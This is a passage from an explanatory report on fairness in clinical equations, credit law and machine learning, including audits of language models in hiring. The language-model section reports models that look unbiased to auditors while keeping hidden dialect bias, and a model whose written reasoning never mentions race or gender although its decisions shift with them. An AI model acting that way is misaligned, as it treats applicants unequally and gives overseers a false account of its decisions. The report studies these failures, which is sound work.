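### Race-free clinical equations

Doctors used race-adjusted equations for years and then began to replace them, and the evidence on removing race is mixed. To assess a patient's lungs, a doctor compares the volume of air the patient can breathe out with the volume expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Older equations also adjusted for race, which lowered the expected volume for Black patients, so the same measurement looked healthier in a Black patient than in a white one. If pollution or poverty had reduced lung function among the Black people whose measurements set the standard, the equations treated that damage as normal.

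*Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Testing* (Diao et al., 2024) compared the older equations with race-free ones using data on 369,077 people in the United States and Britain. It estimated that switching would increase the number of Black Americans classified as having one type of lung impairment by 141% and reduce the number of white Americans by 69%. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The two sets of equations were about equally good at distinguishing people who would later fall ill or die from those who would not, so the race adjustment added little useful information.

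A diagnosis of impairment can also disqualify people from some jobs. The same study estimated that the change could alter eligibility for such jobs for 2.28 million people. A Black firefighter whose lungs now count as impaired might gain access to treatment or compensation but lose the job. Even if the new equation describes a patient's lungs more accurately, whether it helps the patient depends on what the result is used to decide.

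Removing race from the estimate of kidney function changed its accuracy. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation introduced in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of 20.9, and could not have started accumulating time until the disease got worse.

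In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, Inker and colleagues (2021) compared several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table shows the median errors, in the same units as the threshold of 20.

| Equation using creatinine | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
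| 2021 equation, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

As expected from averaging across groups, the new equation underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in other patients. The error for Black patients is about as large as before, but in the opposite direction. This helps those who need a transplant, because they qualify sooner. It could harm those who want to donate a kidney or who need a drug that doctors withhold or give in smaller doses when kidney function is poor.

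Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. Race had partly stood in for something the creatinine test did not capture, so a better measurement made race less necessary. A clinic that can afford the second test can leave out race without accepting the larger error.

Changing the equation did not restore the waiting time that Black patients had already lost. From January 2023, the US transplant network required hospitals to identify Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and to correct their records. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 had gained an average of two years of credited waiting time, according to the Associated Press. Hospitals had to know each patient's race to make these corrections, so removing race from the equation accounts for only part of the gain in transplant access.

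### The case for blinding

The decision to include or exclude group membership can depend on more than predictive accuracy. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, who criticise blinding for its effects on patients, accept that there may be good reasons to keep race out of diagnosis, such as guarding against the belief that races are biologically distinct. A form that adds points for being Black or Asian can encourage that belief each time a doctor uses it.

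Race is also a crude measure of biology. The category "Asian" covers people with family origins in India, China and the Philippines, whose risks differ. A model that uses this category averages their risks, just as a blind model averages everyone's. Using the category reduces the error for Asian patients as a whole but can increase it for a subgroup whose risk is closer to that of white patients. If diet, ancestry or living conditions cause the difference in risk, measuring them directly would help more people than recording race.

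A bank that records ethnicity to correct its model also gives its staff information they could use to discriminate. A model that uses group data can itself do harm if its training labels are biased. Suppose managers have long given women lower ratings than men for the same work. A model trained to predict those ratings, with sex among its inputs, would lower every woman's score. Removing sex from the inputs would remove the direct penalty, though proxies could restore part of it. The diabetes and kidney studies avoid the problem of biased labels because they compare predictions with laboratory results.

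Another argument for removing group membership is equal treatment. Under a group-aware rule, two people with identical finances can receive different decisions because of their race or sex. Such differences are easier to defend in diabetes screening, where testing one patient takes nothing from another and the aim is to give both good advice, than in college admissions, where a place given to one applicant is unavailable to others. People who object to group-aware rules may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for equal treatment, but they cannot assume that removing group membership will benefit the disadvantaged group.

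### What US and EU law allow in December 2026

US credit law requires lenders to use group-blind rules for most decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, except where the law provides otherwise. This rules out separate thresholds by race or sex in ordinary lending. It also largely prevents lenders from using these characteristics to train a model, though they may use such data to test their own compliance.

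The rules for age are different. A statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as an input, as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones.

The CFPB changed other parts of the regulation in April 2026, removing the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that had an unjustified discriminatory effect, even without intent (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The regulation still prohibits lenders from using neutral-looking criteria as proxies to intentionally help or harm a protected group. A lender that adds a proxy for race to raise Black applicants' scores could therefore break the rule, while one whose proxies unintentionally lower those scores would not.

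The amendments also narrowed the exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans designed for groups with poor access to credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

The changes took effect on 21 July 2026 and face two lawsuits. Fair-housing groups and two firms filed the first in May, arguing that the Act itself allows claims based on discriminatory effects. They did not ask the court to suspend the changes, and written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair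 Lending Protections*.

The European Union now lets more organisations use group data to find and correct bias. Article 10(5) of its AI Act used to let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data for this purpose. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

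Article 4a applies to what EU law calls special categories of data, including ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. An organisation may process these data only when strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed them. The article does not oblige users of high-risk systems, or providers and users of other systems, to look for bias. The wider duties for many high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

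The organisation must also delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a is therefore better suited to testing and retraining a model than to running one that needs every applicant's ethnicity. A European clinic or bank could use it to check whether a score that omits ethnicity underestimates one group's risk, but would need another legal basis to add ethnicity to the score permanently.

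## Language models trained to avoid visible bias

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work with ordinary text, in which names, dialects and life histories reveal people's race and sex. Developers cannot simply delete this information from the inputs, so they train the model not to produce biased statements. This makes the model look fairer, but it treats people more fairly only if its ratings of a group's members change along with what it writes about the group.

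### How training on human preferences works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model absorbs the stereotypes in that text. Developers then show people several answers to the same question, ask which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. This training on human feedback is a large part of what researchers call alignment.

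If raters prefer an answer that declines to generalise about an ethnic group to one that calls the group lazy, training makes answers like the latter rarer. But if no comparison involves two job applicants who write in different dialects, training does not directly push the model to rate them equally. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues point out in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and standard American English alike.

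### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues tested five families of models, the newest a 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave the models tweets in African American English and standard English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, and compared what the models predicted about the writers. The prompts never mentioned race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

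To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the group | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only text in the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

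The first change is large, and the second is small enough to be chance. Human feedback therefore did not make the hidden associations worse, but it made a model that still had them look much better to an auditor who asked about African Americans only by name. These models are now old, and the two versions may have differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show how strongly a current model reacts to dialect.

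### Word associations that grew stronger

In one later experiment, hidden bias increased after alignment. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B using 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment cut the rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, the rate rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

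Sun and colleagues think the result arises because "black" and "white" are also colours. They took a smaller Llama 3 model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for these two words in a pairing prompt. They then inserted these activations into the processing of a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. In the aligned model, this pushed the answer towards colour about as much as activations from a prompt explicitly about colours did. In the base model, it did not push the answer towards colour. If the aligned model does not detect that a question could be about race, its training against racist answers may have no effect.

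The same ambiguity weakens the case that alignment harms people. A model that pairs the colour black with guilt is repeating an old metaphor and may not treat Black people worse. When the researchers replaced the colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's rate of biased associations fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing. They count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is reasonable for text that people will read, but it reveals little about how a model would rate named job applicants.

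### Questions where group differences matter

Users can also try to remove bias by instructing a model to ignore group membership. This backfires when the right answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight tests of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. One question asks which item a shop that bans headwear could forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

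Each test produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of distinctions the model wrongly draws in the other 1,000 questions. Suppose a model answers 600 of the first set correctly and draws 200 unjustified distinctions in the second. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800 = 0.75. After an instruction to ignore groups, it might answer 300 correctly and draw 50 unjustified distinctions, for scores of 0.30 and 300/350 = 0.86. A test that counted only unjustified distinctions would record an improvement.

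Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. They then tried four debiasing instructions on three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would, after the instruction, answer that neither sex was. If a worker asked about religious dress, a model given such an instruction could fail to mention a legal right.

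Half of the tests depend on disputed value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. But the instructions also lowered scores on most of the factual tests, by a smaller amount. The failure may be easier to fix than these results suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models fall back on equal treatment when one question requires them to find a relevant difference and decide what follows from it. Splitting the task into those two steps produced significantly better answers across ten models and four benchmarks.

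### Hiring tests that change direction

To test for hiring bias, researchers give a model CVs that are identical except for a name or another sign of the applicant's group. Several recent audits find that the usual gap has reversed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of CVs with distinctively Black and White names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, selected CVs with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. A large field experiment with US employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

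The flip persists in some models released in 2026. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by 0.67, 1.04 and 1.60 points, although GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting. All five, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also released in 2026, gave women's names higher scores, though the difference was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B.

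Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first overcorrected and later moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account. They favored White names by 2.12 points in 2023, favored Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed almost no gap in 2026. But the audit includes only one model from 2023, and the models differ in size and training data as well as alignment, so the cause remains unproven.

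Other audits find the older pattern, in which models favour White or male candidates. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. In tests on 550 real CVs, the models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, according to HR Dive. Embedding models do not write answers, so training a chatbot to avoid offensive statements may not reduce their bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from CVs but left subtle cultural cues. Language models still ranked Chinese men first most often and tended to rank Malay and Indian candidates last.

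Some results depend on race and gender together. In a study of about 361,000 invented CVs, summarised by its researchers in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), all five models scored women higher, but most scored Black men below White men. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black women scored 0.38 points above White men on a 100-point scale, and Black men 0.30 points below them. In an audit that compared only Black with White applicants, these differences would mostly have cancelled out. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which tested a human-resources CV, one model marked down White men and another marked down only Black men, though the second result was weaker.

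In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in advance, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Whether Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings or rankings mattered about as much as the applicant's group.

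### What changes the sign

The same model can favour different groups in different tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, but women when it gave scores out of 100 in the VoxDev study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored women higher in that study, but *FAIRE* (2025) found that the model put men first when ranking candidates. The tests also used different CVs and instructions, so the answer format may not be the only reason for the differences.

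*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on the same CVs in different contexts. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no gap between groups. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for written reasoning before the decision removed this gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description made little difference, so those phrases do not explain why the models favoured Black applicants.

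Written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The wording of a job advert also matters. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates while acting as recruiters, and to rate their own interest in the jobs while acting as job seekers. These are average ratings out of 10.

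| Role | Style of advert | Ratings | Higher-rated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Competitive | Women 6.72, men 6.85 | Men, by 0.13 |
| Recruiter | Cooperative | Women 7.53, men 7.11 | Women, by 0.42 |
| Recruiter | Inclusive | Black 8.45, White 7.16 | Black, by 1.29 |
| Recruiter | "Cultural fit" | Black 6.25, White 6.16 | Black, by 0.09 |
| Job seeker | Inclusive | Black 8.48, White 8.11 | Black, by 0.37 |
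| Job seeker | "Cultural fit" | Black 6.88, White 7.42 | White, by 0.54 |

The gender gap changes sign in the recruiter test, but the racial gap changes sign only when the models play job seekers. The adverts were synthetic. The study tested how wording changed each group's ratings, but it did not test whether a gap as small as 0.13 could be due to chance.

### From test ratings to real jobs

None of these audits observed who got a job. The VoxDev study estimates that its scoring gaps could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the United States. This estimate assumes that employers advance everyone who scores at least 80 out of 100 and use the models for entry-level jobs. A recruiter might ignore the score or rely on it heavily. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated biased AI and followed its recommendations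 up to 90% of the time, but that too was a laboratory task.

Some real-world complaints do not match the recent audits. According to Gao and colleagues, a US federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true, and the case does not show how a language model would treat the same people.

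A gap between groups can also shrink when it changes direction. If human recruiters favour White applicants by 1.6 points and a model favours Black applicants by 0.6 points, switching to the model reverses the gap but narrows it. White applicants could still object to being turned down because of their names, just as Black applicants could before.

### Editing what the model represents

Newer methods change a model's internal activations instead of penalising what it writes. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model processed a CV, they moved its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

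edited activations = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is v's position along u, and b is the midpoint. If texts about one group average 2 along the direction and texts about the other average 6, every CV ends up at 4.

In four open models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a clue that ordinary anonymisation would leave in place. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

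Sun and colleagues reduced bias by making race more prominent. They trained the early layers of a small Llama 3 model on 431 pairs of prompts and answers. The prompts used "black" and "white" ambiguously, and the answers took both words to refer to race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 42.3% on implicit prompts and from 61.1% to 11.5% on explicit ones. The share of responses that failed to answer the question rose from 0.7% to 3.7%, and to about 17% when the researchers trained all the layers or only the later ones.

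These approaches address different failures, although they appear to conflict. In the word-pairing test the model missed a racial meaning, while in the CV test it let race affect a decision where race was irrelevant. Developers need to know which failure they face before choosing an edit. Neutralising race throughout a model might make it worse at questions like the one about the hijab, and a general knowledge test could easily fail to detect this. An employer that uses a commercial model through a website usually cannot edit the model's activations, so it depends on the developer to do so.

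## Closing a gap by making people worse off

Many fairness corrections limit the gap between two groups. Such a limit does not guarantee the second of the five premises set out earlier, that the gap closes because the disadvantaged group's treatment improves. Sometimes the easiest way to meet the limit is to select fewer people from both groups.

### Why a limit on the gap permits losses

Suppose a bank approves 30% of group A and 70% of group B, and a regulator allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. Approval rates of 60% and 70% would comply, but so would 20% and 30%. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that such a limit doesn't set the approval rates themselves, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets it.

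Changing a lending decision adds the fewest errors on average when the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is close to 50%. If group B has the higher approval rate, refusing its applicants who have a 51% chance of repaying narrows the gap and adds almost no errors on average. Raising group A's rate all the way to group B's would mean approving people with a high predicted chance of default. The most accurate compromise therefore often lowers group B's rate.

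Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 80 in white patients. The hospital flags more borderline Black patients for follow-up. This raises their figure to 70 but causes more false alarms, and the hospital judges that going further would cause too many. To close the remaining gap, it reclassifies borderline white patients as low-risk until the tool catches only 70 of every 100 cancers in white patients too. This last step makes the tool miss ten more of every 100 cancers in white patients and doesn't help any Black patients.

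### The most accurate rule under a limit

Better methods would not necessarily prevent such losses. Yang and colleagues study the best possible rule, which a developer could find only by knowing exactly how likely each kind of person is to be qualified. Without a fairness limit, this rule selects everyone whose chance of being qualified is above a cut-off, c. The cut-off depends on how bad it is to select an unqualified person compared with rejecting a qualified one, and is 50% if the two mistakes are equally serious.

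With a limit on the gap, the best rule selects a person if

chance of being qualified > c + λ × correction

Here λ is the price of unfairness, set just high enough to meet the limit. The correction measures how much selecting people with certain features favours the advantaged group. For demographic parity and a group-blind rule, with B as the advantaged group, it is

correction = (B's share of people with these features ÷ B's share of everyone) − (A's share of people with these features ÷ A's share of everyone)

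The threshold is higher for people whose features are more typical of group B and lower for people whose features are more typical of group A. The formula for equal opportunity is the same, except that it includes only qualified people.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply for loans, and the applicants fall into three cells based on their features. A group-blind rule must treat both groups the same within a cell.

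| Cell | Group A | Group B | Chance of repaying | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 200 | 300 | 90% | 0.6/0.5 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.4 |
| P | 100 | 400 | 56% | 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 |
| L | 700 | 300 | 45% | 0.3/0.5 − 0.7/0.5 = −0.8 |

Under the old rule, which has a cut-off of 50%, the bank approves cells H and P, giving approval rates of 30% for group A and 70% for group B. The regulator then limits the gap to 10 points. At λ = 0.06, the thresholds become 52.4% for H, 57.2% for P and 45.2% for L, so the bank approves only H. The approval rates fall to 20% for group A and 30% for group B. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, but group A loses 100 of its 300 loans and group B loses 400 of its 700.

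The bank drops P because this adds fewer mistakes than approving L. Of the 500 people in P, 280 would repay and 220 would default, so refusing them all adds 280 mistakes and removes 220, a net increase of 60. Approving all 1,000 people in L would add 550 mistakes and remove 450, a net increase of 100. Since L has twice as many people as P, dropping P is cheaper than adding all of L whenever

P's chance − c < 2 × (c − L's chance)

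In the example, 6 points is less than 2 × 5 points. The bank could also meet the limit by approving a random three-quarters of L, but that would still add 75 mistakes. If people in L had a 49% chance of repaying, approving all of them would add only 20 mistakes, and both groups would gain.

### Masked candidates

The 100 members of group A in cell P lose their loans because most people with the same features belong to group B. Yang and colleagues call such people masked candidates. For example, a member of group A might live in a neighbourhood where most residents belong to group B. Masking can also help people. If the bank approved cell L to help group A, the 300 members of group B in that cell would get loans too.

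The correction would raise the repayment rate among group A's approved members from about 79% to 90%, because the people who lost approval were borderline cases. A bank that monitored only the quality of its loans would see an improvement and miss the harm.

Yang and colleagues also prove conditions under which both groups must move in the same direction. A cell's decision changes when λ equals (chance of being qualified − c) / correction, which is 0.05 for P, 0.0625 for L and 1 for H. Neither group's rate can rise if this value is lower for every cell with a positive correction than for every cell with a negative one, and neither can fall if it is higher. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since both groups lose in the example even though it meets neither condition, with H having the highest value and P the lowest.

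### What changes when the rule can use group membership

A group-aware rule can raise the threshold for everyone in group B and lower it for everyone in group A, whatever their other features. In the example, the bank can now meet the limit with the fewest mistakes by approving 300 of group A's 700 members in cell L, chosen by lottery. Approval rates become 60% and 70%, and nobody loses a loan. The bank makes 30 extra mistakes, half as many as under the group-blind rule.

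Yang and colleagues prove that this protection is general. Under the best group-aware rule, the targeted rate, such as the selection rate or true positive rate, never falls for the disadvantaged group and never rises for the advantaged group. Tightening the limit can only move each group's rate further in the same direction. Laws that forbid separate thresholds, as US credit law does, therefore remove a guarantee that the disadvantaged group's rate will not fall.

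Even when the group gains, the share of its selected members who are qualified stays the same or falls, because everyone the rule adds was below the old cut-off. In the example, this share drops from 79% to 62%. New borrowers who default may also be worse off.

The guarantee can hold without the disadvantaged group gaining anything. If people in cell L had only a 40% chance of repaying, the cheapest group-aware rule would level down by refusing 300 of group B's 400 members in cell P and leaving group A at 30%.

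It also protects only the group with the lower targeted rate, which may not be the group the regulator wants to help. In the example from Ben-Porat and colleagues described earlier, the group with fewer loans had the higher targeted rate, so imposing equal opportunity left it with even fewer.

Ben-Porat and colleagues trace this harm to a mismatch between how much people benefit from a loan and how much the regulator assumes they do. In the example, every borrower benefits equally, but equal opportunity counts only loans to people who will repay. The researchers also show when a mismatch is harmless. If the regulator's estimate of each person's benefit is wrong by at most a factor of α, the correction is sure to help the right group when the regulator's measure of welfare differs between the groups by more than a factor of α². With errors of up to 20%, or α = 1.2, this guarantee requires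 one group's measured welfare to be more than 1.44 times the other's.

Real models only estimate people's chances. In *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, Nachum and Jiang (2019) trained simple linear models on census, crime and reoffending data under increasingly tight limits. As the limit tightened, a group's average prediction sometimes rose and then fell, or fell and then rose.

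Separate thresholds can have the same problem if the scores rank people badly. In an example that Nachum and Jiang constructed, the most accurate rule selects 25% of the disadvantaged group and 75% of the other group. If the selection rates may differ by at most 25 percentage points, the most accurate rule selects everyone in the disadvantaged group and 75% of the other. If the rates must be equal, it selects 75% of both. The disadvantaged group then still gets more places than it would with no limit, but a quarter fewer than under the 25-point limit.

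### Evidence from hospitals, images and advertising

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) found losses in trained models before Yang and colleagues worked out the theory. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, they tested 25 combinations of medical database, health outcome and patient characteristic, such as race or sex. For each combination, they trained models with increasingly heavy penalties for differences between groups' scores. The penalties made predictions worse within groups on several measures in nearly every case. The study used past records, so it didn't measure whether the worse predictions would harm patients.

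In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) reported a similar pattern in image classifiers that recognise features in photographs of celebrities. Many of the fairness methods they tested narrowed gaps in accuracy by making the classifiers less accurate for every group, including the group that already had the lowest accuracy.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute this loss of accuracy to how closely large models fit their training data. Suppose a model labels every training photo correctly, but labels new photos correctly 95% of the time for one group and 85% for the other. The training photos then show no gap for a fairness penalty to correct, but the penalty can still disrupt training enough to lower accuracy on new photos to 82% and 80%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 because accuracy falls for both groups, and falls further for the group that had the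 higher accuracy. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging fairness methods by accuracy for the worst-served group, which they improved by generating additional, more varied training images, with an emphasis on that group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues then ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On census data, Fairlearn raised the targeted rate for the disadvantaged group and lowered it for the advantaged group under all three fairness measures they tried. An example from IBM's toolkit had the same effect. Because the disadvantaged group gained, these results alone do not prove levelling down, but they leave open whether the other group's loss was necessary for that gain. Standard reports often give only the gap between the groups, so readers cannot see the loss.

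Meta's correction for housing ads shows that losses can also occur in a system in public use. It adjusts bids for ad space without access to each user's race or gender, so it resembles the group-blind case, although competition between advertisers also affects who sees an ad. The legal settlement did not require Meta to prevent total views from falling. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits an ad's budget and found that it reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's method. The drop in reach therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary to reduce the gap.

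### Can levelling down be justified?

Someone who valued only equality would have to call it an improvement if a city closed a housing inequality by abolishing public housing. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Most people who value equality also care how well people live, so they need some other benefit to justify a loss that directly helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss several possible benefits.

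Being denied something that others receive can mark people as inferior in **status**, and withdrawing it from everyone removes that distinction. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the US Supreme Court reasoned that the injury lay in the stigma of unequal treatment, so a government could remedy it by withdrawing a benefit from the favoured group. But withdrawal can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents were then treated equally, but the city had made clear that it preferred closing the pools to letting them swim together.

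Levelling down can also express solidarity. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences while a court considered whether the state could exclude same-sex couples. The halt was meant to be temporary, and gay and lesbian residents saw it as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model's performance for the best-served group until their company made the model work well for everyone. This might work as a protest before release, but it does not justify quietly releasing a model that misses more cancers because that was the easiest way to pass a fairness test.

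The argument for making some people worse off is stronger when positions are scarce. If a college cannot afford to fund women's sports as generously as men's, it may have to cut the men's budget to treat both fairly. Taking away an entrenched advantage can also improve other people's chances when they later compete for jobs or university places.

When the number of places is fixed, however, one group's loss can be another's gain. Scarcity can therefore justify moving places between groups, but not eliminating them. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, treat such moves as redistribution and reserve the term "levelling down" for leaving places unused. By that standard, a university that moves 50 places from one group to another is redistributing them, while the bank that dropped cell P was levelling down, because it withdrew 500 loans and gave none of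 them to anyone else.

### Setting a floor instead of limiting the gap

An alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) proposed early versions, including minimum accuracy and a rule that a new model must not leave a group worse off than the old one. It also warned that forcing groups to have equal rates can produce a useless model if no other model makes the rates match.

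Mittelstadt and colleagues call such floors minimum-rate constraints. Suppose the regulator in the three-cell example removes the limit on the gap and requires the bank to approve at least 65% of each group. Dropping P would no longer help. The group-blind solution that adds the fewest mistakes is to approve half of cell L by lottery, which raises the rates to 65% for group A and 85% for group B. This adds 50 mistakes, fewer than the 60 from dropping P. Both groups gain, but the gap is 20 points instead of 10.

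The same approach worked on the census data. Ordinary demographic parity raised the selection rate for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate gave women the same increase without lowering the men's rate, and the model was more accurate overall. The men's loss was therefore unnecessary. Raising the women's rate to the men's original rate also closed the gap, but reduced accuracy more. The test used separate thresholds for men and women, which the law does not always allow, and assumed that more people could be selected.

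*OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, lets developers require a model to find at least 70% of positive cases in each group. If they instead set a demographic parity limit, they can add a setting that can prevent levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests aiming for equality without leaving any group worse off than it would be without the correction.

Someone still has to choose the floor. If it is too low, it changes nothing, and if it is too high, the model must select many people who are probably unqualified. In a cancer test, too high a floor could lead to unnecessary scans or surgery. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the people responsible for a decision should settle such questions by weighing the harms rather than by mathematical convenience.

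Another option is minimax fairness, which minimises the error rate of the worst-served group. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 20%, raising the first group's rate no longer improves the score. But raising it to 20% does not worsen the score either, so developers need a further rule against needless losses. The choice of measure also matters, because developers who instead maximise the lowest true positive rate can get a perfect score by selecting everyone.

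Fixed capacity limits all these methods. Goethals and colleagues prove that when an organisation with a set number of places does as much as possible for the worst-off group, it equalises the harm between groups, which usually leaves the better-off group worse off. Across six datasets, the average loss in precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points for demographic parity and from almost zero to 1.4 points for equal opportunity.

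An organisation that can add places may not have to take any away. Suppose it selects 30% of all applicants, and the disadvantaged group makes up 20% of applicants. Goethals and colleagues' formula shows that adding places for at most 7.5% of all applicants would achieve demographic parity without taking places from the other group. Equal opportunity could require more, because if the model ranks the disadvantaged group's members very badly, the organisation might have to select all of them to find the qualified ones.

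## Learning from data that earlier decisions selected

A bank must predict who will repay from its past loans, which show only whether the people it approved repaid. This kind of selection often violates the third premise behind fairness corrections, that the data used to measure a gap resemble the people the model will be applied to. Depending on how developers treat the missing outcomes, a model can repeat earlier discrimination, reverse it, or appear to meet a fairness requirement that it violates.

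### Outcomes that nobody observes

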